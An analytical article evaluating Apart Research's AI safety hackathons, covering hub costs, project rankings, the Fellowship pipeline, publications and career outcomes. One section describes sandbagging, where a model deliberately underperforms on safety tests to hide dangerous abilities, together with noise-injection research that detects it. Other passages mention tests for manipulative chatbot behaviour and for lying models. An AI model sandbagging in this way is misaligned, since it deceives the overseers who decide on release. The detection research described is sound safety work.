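Many participants arrived expecting to build a product rather than do research. The organisers called this an "MVP mindset", after "minimum viable product", the simplest usable version of a product. They noticed it during a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, early enough for the mentors to redirect teams. Yixiong had seen something similar at Georgia Tech, where participants wanted to use software they already knew and thought anything new would put them at a disadvantage.

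The two Mexican hubs cost 38,728 pesos, or about $35 per person. Universities and a state innovation centre provided free venues, but that explains only a little of the difference from Bogotá, where the house cost $16 per person. Bogotá's catering alone cost $48 per attendee. The Mexican hubs also relied on a lot of unpaid work. Preparation took about three months, and the weekend involved six organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six volunteers, though some people may have had more than one role.

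One of the 19 projects ranked in the top 20% of the whole hackathon, and four ranked in the top half. A typical set of 19 would have had about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half. The organisers consider this notable for a group with almost no experience, which is fair. They also write that prior experience mattered less than they had expected, but these rankings are, if anything, weak evidence that it did matter. Apart chose one project for its Fellowship. The project proposes how a middle power could use regulation to protect its sovereignty over AI.

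### Do hubs lead to better projects?

Gelves also published a table of results by city, based on Apart's internal catalogue of submissions. The 17 hub cities accounted for 129 of the 216 submissions, and the other 87 came from elsewhere.

| Slice of the 216 entries | From hub cities (129 entries) | From elsewhere (87 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% (about 43) | 30, or 23% of their entries | 13, or 15% |
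| Top 10% (about 22) | 10, or 8% | 12, or 14% |
| Top 5% (about 11) | 5, or 4% | 6, or 7% |

Hub cities did better by the broadest measure and worse by the two stricter ones. Four of the six winning teams also came from outside the hub cities, including both winners in Asia-Pacific and the only one in Africa. Much of the hubs' success came from Bogotá. The other 16 cities had 24 of their 118 entries (20%) in the top 20%, and only six in the top 10%.

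These differences could easily be due to chance. If the top 20% had been chosen at random from all entries, a gap at least as large as the one between 23% and 15%, in either direction, would appear about one time in six. The same is true of the gap in the top 10%, which runs the other way.

Even a much clearer difference would not show that hubs improve the work, partly because the table shows where teams said they were, not whether they went to a hub. Bogotá is the only city for which Gelves counted just the teams in the house. He has 14 projects for Mérida and Guadalajara, while AI Safety México counted 19. Only three of its participants were online, so some teams at the hubs probably gave a different location. The guest list for the local *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* in Da Nang has 16 people, but the table has only one project from the city. New Delhi has the most projects, 21, but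 Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) advertised the hub there for the Saturday only, so many of those teams may have done most of their work at home.

People also chose whether to go to a hub. Someone willing to spend a weekend in a house with strangers may be keener than someone who registers from home, while an experienced researcher may see less need to go. Bogotá's organiser turned away about two thirds of his applicants. That selection may have contributed as much to his hub's good results as anything that happened in the house.

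The prizes are even harder to compare because Apart divided them by region, so a team in Bogotá never competed with one in Bengaluru for a prize. Latin America had three of the six winners, although its hub cities produced only 45 of the 129 hub-city entries. Asia-Pacific had two winners and Africa one. The scores may also have depended on the region. Electric Sheep and Apart Research told participants in Bengaluru that judges from institutions in their region would review their work. If every region had its own judges, a generous group could have raised many of its local projects in the global ranking.

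A hub with too many good applicants could run a better test. Gelves, for instance, could have chosen the 120 most promising people, drawn lots for the 60 invitations, and encouraged the rest to take part online. Judges who did not know where each team had worked could then have scored both groups' reports.

### Is organisers' time the real limit?

Gelves argues that he was limited by organisers' time rather than by talent or money. Far more people applied than he could take, newcomers won awards, and the event was cheap. But he had a full-time job and had to organise on nights and weekends. Participants wanted to continue their projects afterwards, and he did not have enough time to support them.

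Time was clearly scarce. AI Safety México also relied entirely on volunteers, and Yixiong and Parv concluded that hackathons generally take a lot of effort. Apart can provide the topic and run the competition, but local hosts still have to find a venue and order lunch.

Money may still have been a limit. Gelves is asking for funding to do this work full-time, and a salary would give him the time. It would probably also cost much more than a few weekends at $3,430 each, so $104 per person is a poor guide to the cost of his proposal. Talent was also short in some respects. Many people applied, but Gelves writes that Colombia's best technical people in AI safety are few and mostly live abroad, which is why his technical mentors were online. He also still needs an experienced co-director.

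Both detailed accounts come from people who want support for more events. Gelves invites funders to write to him, and AI Safety México concludes that its results justify further investment. The praise from the Brazilian and London hosts appeared under Apart's request for money, and Araujo was one of the donors. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and Gelves reports many failures. But people whose hubs attracted few participants and produced no reports have little reason to write about them, so the hubs with published accounts probably did better than most.

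## What happens to projects after the weekend

Most sprint projects end with the judges' review. Apart invites a small share of teams to continue, and since 2023 it has helped some of them work towards a published paper. At first the only next step was the Fellowship. In late 2024, Apart added a shorter stage before it, called the Studio, to make the process more efficient.

### From sprint to Studio to Fellowship

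In its November 2025 appeal, Apart Research said the sprint lasts 48 hours, the Studio four to six weeks and the Fellowship four to six months. Each Studio participant cost about $1,000 and each fellow about $5,000, and partners gave at least as much again in free computing. A year earlier, it had put the average direct cost of a fellow at around $3,000, so either the programme had become more expensive or the newer figure includes more staff time.

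The Studio had two parts, according to Apart Research's *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!*, a guide for new participants. Teams spent about two weeks turning their report into something they could share, typically a blog post, and then about four weeks writing a formal research proposal, possibly for a funder. They had to manage their own work, but Apart's staff gave feedback on request. If Apart turned down a team's proposal, it could still invite a reliable member to join another team in the Fellowship.

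In May 2026, Apart's fellowships page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, still described the Studio. According to the page, Apart usually invited the top 5% to 20% of projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants went on to the Fellowship. These figures imply that roughly 2% to 8% of projects reached the Fellowship, or about five to 19 projects from a sprint with 234 entries, like the one in September 2026.

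Fellows work remotely for at least ten hours a week and are the lead authors of any paper. Apart provides a project manager, computing and travel support, but by default no stipend. Across its fellowship programmes, 74% of participants were working professionals and the rest were students, with a median of 4.3 years of professional experience. The typical participant was therefore a professional fairly early in their career rather than an undergraduate.

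Apart calls the process a funnel "with a wide entry and a narrow exit", and sees letting people go after a sprint or the Studio as an advantage. Someone with a job can try research for a weekend without taking a career break. Apart can then spend its money on those who did best, whatever their credentials, and the others leave with some experience and a report to show.

The argument makes financial sense, since a fellow costs over a hundred times as much as a sprint participant, but it depends on a weekend report being a fair sample of someone's ability. The format favours people who work fast and happen to find good teammates, and a careful researcher whose experiment fails on Sunday afternoon may look no better than a careless one.

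### The route in late 2026

By October 2026, Apart Research listed only Sprints and Fellowships as its programmes for people entering the field. For both the November and December sprints, it promised selected teams would continue through the Fellowship and didn't mention the Studio. By December, its website menu also listed "Grand Challenges", research programmes on hard open problems. Apart has probably closed the Studio or made it part of the Fellowship, though it doesn't seem to have announced the Studio's end.

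If the Studio has gone, Apart now has to choose its fellows, its most expensive decision, after seeing only a weekend's work. By Apart's own figures, the two stages together cost roughly $7,500 per fellow when 40% of Studio participants advance, because each fellow accounts for 2.5 Studio places. If Apart instead gave Fellowship places to everyone it would have invited to the Studio, and only 40% were suitable, each suitable fellow would cost about $12,500. Skipping the Studio saves money only if at least two thirds of the people chosen are suitable. Apart may manage that now that it can pick from much larger sprints. The 40% probably also understates how many were suitable, since some people are likely to have left the Studio for lack of time.

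The Fellowship also has several versions. In Partnered Fellowships, which last about 16 weeks, an outside organisation sets the research question. Some recruit directly. In 2026, Apart Research took applications for one on secure program synthesis (roughly, generating software that is secure by design) and required no specific background. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive, describes another version in which fellows work full-time and in person for six to eight weeks. This format may produce papers faster, but it gives up much of what Apart had presented as its main advantage, that people don't have to relocate or interrupt their careers.

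### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

The best-documented path from a sprint to a major conference began at the June 2024 hackathon on deception, which had 189 participants and 21 final entries. Cameron Tice, Philipp Kreer, Fedor Ryzhenkov, Nathan Helm-Burger and Prithviraj Singh Shahani worked on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Developers and governments use tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a dangerous model that hides its abilities might be released.

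The team reasoned that sandbagging is harder than trying one's best, because a model has to be able to solve the problem and also avoid giving the right answer. Slight damage to the model might therefore break the avoidance first. The team added random noise to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and tested it again as the noise increased. An ordinary model got worse, but a sandbagging model first got better, shortly before the noise reached the level at which an ordinary model would lose the ability altogether. According to *Finding deception in language models*, this worked on two small models with freely available weights, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small.

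At that stage, the team had tested the method on models it had told to underperform. One of its members later reported in a comment that it also worked on models trained to underperform, and needed at most about a tenth of the computing power of existing alternatives. But the noise didn't fully restore a model's performance, so the team was developing the method as a warning sign rather than a way to measure what a model can do. Another reader asked why the team had added noise inside the model instead of to its inputs or outputs, and pointed out that developers sometimes train models to withstand noise, which might defeat the test.

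By the end of 2024 the team had a workshop paper, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues), at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper had three additional authors, including Jacob Haimes, an Apart fellow who had spoken at the hackathon. A later version, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, appeared in the main proceedings of NeurIPS 2025. The whole process took about a year and a half and began before the Studio existed, so the project succeeded through the kind of direct route that Apart now seems to be using again.

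It is still unclear how well any such method would work on a model that sandbags without being told or trained to. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own detection exercise, using models that hid their abilities unless given a password. It found that two other techniques for examining a model's internals were useful but "fragile and easily confused", so they could miss sandbagging. The institute also warned that password-locked models may not resemble models that sandbag on their own. The same caution applies to the models that Tice's team told or trained to fail. The institute suggested that a truly deceptive model might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to hold back.

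Tice had recently graduated in biology, and the hackathon was his first chance to lead an AI safety project. He wrote at the time that he hoped it would start a career change. He later founded Geodesic Research, which works on the safety of "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Shahani's portfolio helped him get a position at Anthropic. Ryzhenkov already worked in AI safety, at Palisade Research, so his current job can't count as a result of the sprint.

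### Neurons, test tasks and two doubtful cases

Some projects never become papers but still find readers. "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, has the most votes of any post on LessWrong's list of posts that came from the Alignment Jams. The title's odd grammar is a joke about the word "an". A language model has to anticipate the next word to choose between "a" and "an", which makes the choice a neat small example for interpretability researchers. The post dates from an early period of their field, though GPT-2 was already an old model by then.

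Apart Research reports two outcomes that a count of publications would miss: METR's hackathon produced hundreds of test tasks, and Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff largely because of a hackathon project. Apart doesn't specify that the project came from METR's hackathon, although that seems likely.

Two of the better-known papers associated with Apart are harder to credit to the sprints. One is "The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" (Barone et al., 2023), about a coding weakness that gets worse in larger models. In a reply under the mid-2023 funding request, Kran cited it as a product of Apart's publication process but didn't say it began at a hackathon.

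The other is DarkBench, which tests chatbots for "dark patterns", the kind of manipulative design tricks found on some websites. It earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, another leading conference, and led the EU's AI Office to invite Kran to help with tests for manipulation. Apart Research lists it first among its research highlights, but again doesn't trace it to a sprint. Akash Kundu, one of its first authors, received an honourable mention at the June 2024 hackathon for a different project, which tested how well models lie in the party game Werewolf. He now works for Apart. The sprint may have helped Apart find or keep a good researcher, but that isn't a reason to count DarkBench as a sprint result.

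### What the totals can and cannot show

In November 2025, Apart counted 5,000 participants, 485 reports, 105 fellows with 22 peer-reviewed publications, and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. About 2% of participants had therefore become fellows, and 0.6% had a job or other position that Apart counted as a placement.

The 0.6% placement rate is weaker evidence against the programme than it seems, because many participants were not looking for a new job and a programme with such wide entry will lose most people early. Apart's count also misses some placements. But it is unclear what counts as a placement. In mid-2025, Apart Research listed METR, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the employers, but the largest group was at Martian, an AI company that had also run a fellowship with Apart. Some of the earliest jobs were at Apart itself. The jobs at Martian and Apart may be good ones,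 but they are weaker evidence that employers with no connection to Apart value the programme.

Apart attributes its 22 papers to its fellows, not to particular reports, so dividing them by the 485 reports to get 4.5% doesn't show how many reports become papers. Fellows on a partner's project may never have written a sprint report on it, and a paper like DarkBench may have started elsewhere. One report can also lead to both a workshop paper and a conference paper. In late 2024, Apart Research counted 13 papers but listed six at main conferences and nine at workshops, a total of 15, probably because two papers appeared at both.

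Timing distorts the ratio too. If a paper takes 18 months, as the sandbagging project did, no report from the summer of 2025 could have produced one by November. A run of large sprints would lower the ratio at first, even if the work were just as good. The 485 figure was also probably out of date. Measuring a real conversion rate would require following every report from the same sprint for two or three years. For the June 2024 hackathon, at least one of 21 reports led to a main conference paper, also nearly 5%, but other teams from that weekend may have published too.

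Comparing papers with fellows makes more sense. There was about one paper for every five fellows, or roughly one per team if teams had four or five members. That would be a good record for part-time newcomers, although a few productive teams may have written many of the papers.

The newer totals suggest that a smaller share of projects now leads to a fellowship. In October 2026, Apart counted more than 1,700 projects but still gave the number of fellows as "100+". Even if there were just under 200 fellows, their number had less than doubled while the number of projects had more than tripled. Apart also reported more than 60 publications but didn't describe them as "peer-reviewed", so the new figure probably includes other kinds of work and can't be compared with the earlier 22.

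### Is the research any good?

In 2023, Renan Araujo had doubts about the quality of the research, which made him wonder whether Apart put too much emphasis on publishing it. He also acknowledged that journals and conferences provide outside criticism and that the prospect of a paper motivates people. He asked for someone with more technical expertise to assess the work.

Kran cited the judges' reactions and invited sceptics to read the projects, which were public. He also argued that people in AI safety underrate academic publishing as a way to train researchers. Publishing gives a team a deadline and produces code, a talk and a poster as well as a paper. Erin Robertson, the London host, added that OpenAI had cited one team's work on its blog.

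Kran's answer is convincing about training but doesn't settle whether the work is good. Judges' pleasant surprise at what a team did in a weekend doesn't show that the result is useful to other researchers. Peer review is better evidence, but it covers only the few projects that Apart chose to develop, and workshops usually have a lower bar than main conferences.

The ordinary projects are much more mixed. In June 2026, Apart Research's sprint page, *Develop breakthrough ideas*, listed among its "Publications From Hackathons" a comparison of five ways to detect hidden backdoors in computer code. The team used 20 examples, and all five methods caught every backdoor, so the test was too easy to show which was best, though the team still argued that its own method gave fuller explanations. This is a reasonable first attempt, but most researchers would not call it a publication.

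### The evidence on careers

Apart relies heavily on personal stories. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security and traces all her AI security work back to Apart. Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, went on to produce five papers and lead research at Martian. One reason for this emphasis is fundraising. During its 2025 campaign, Apart wrote that anecdotes mattered more in fundraising than it had expected and that it had used them too little.

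The stories show that a sprint can change someone's career, but not how often this happens. People who gained nothing from a weekend are unlikely to write a testimonial, and Apart naturally picks the best ones. This selection is the main problem, and the individual claims may well be accurate. When an earlier reviewer wondered whether one of its funding applications exaggerated, Apart replied that it had been "quite careful not to overstate our case".

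In 2023, Kran wrote that Apart hadn't had the capacity to track everyone's career. Two years later, Apart said it had only limited data on people at local sites and was working on better tracking. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it of several career changes. The 30 placements are therefore probably an undercount, and hubs may account for many of the missing ones.

Surveys are a poor substitute. In mid-2023, Apart Research reported that participants rated their own chance of an AI safety career 9.15% higher after a hackathon. If that means percentage points and holds for all 5,000 participants, the sprints should eventually lead to more than 450 additional careers, about 15 times the number of known placements. Some of those careers may not have started yet, and Apart may have missed others. But people are probably also too optimistic just after an exciting weekend.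 If the 9.15% is a relative increase, say from 20% to just under 22%, the expected number is much smaller.

The most important gap in the evidence is that nobody has compared participants with similar people who did not take part. Tice already wanted to change careers and might have found another way to do so. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the Fellowship saved him one and a half to two years. His estimate does address what difference the Fellowship made, but it depends on his guess about what he would have done without it.

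The cost per additional placement depends heavily on how many people would have found such jobs without Apart. At Apart's 2025 prices, 5,000 sprint participants, 45 Studio participants and 105 fellows would cost about $780,000, or $26,000 for each of the 30 placements. If only a quarter of the people placed needed Apart to get such a job, the cost per additional placement rises to $104,000. Any uncounted placements would lower both figures, and the papers and training also have some value.

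Apart could get a better estimate by comparing teams that narrowly got a Fellowship invitation with teams that narrowly missed one. Because judging is imprecise, the two groups should be quite similar. Apart could look up their papers and jobs two years later, pooling several sprints to get enough teams. This would measure the effect of the Fellowship rather than of the weekend itself, but the Fellowship accounts for most of the spending per person. Apart would need to be able to find people again. It required everyone who signed up for the November 2026 sprint to enter a LinkedIn and a Google Scholar profile or state that they had none, but it made both optional for the December sprint.
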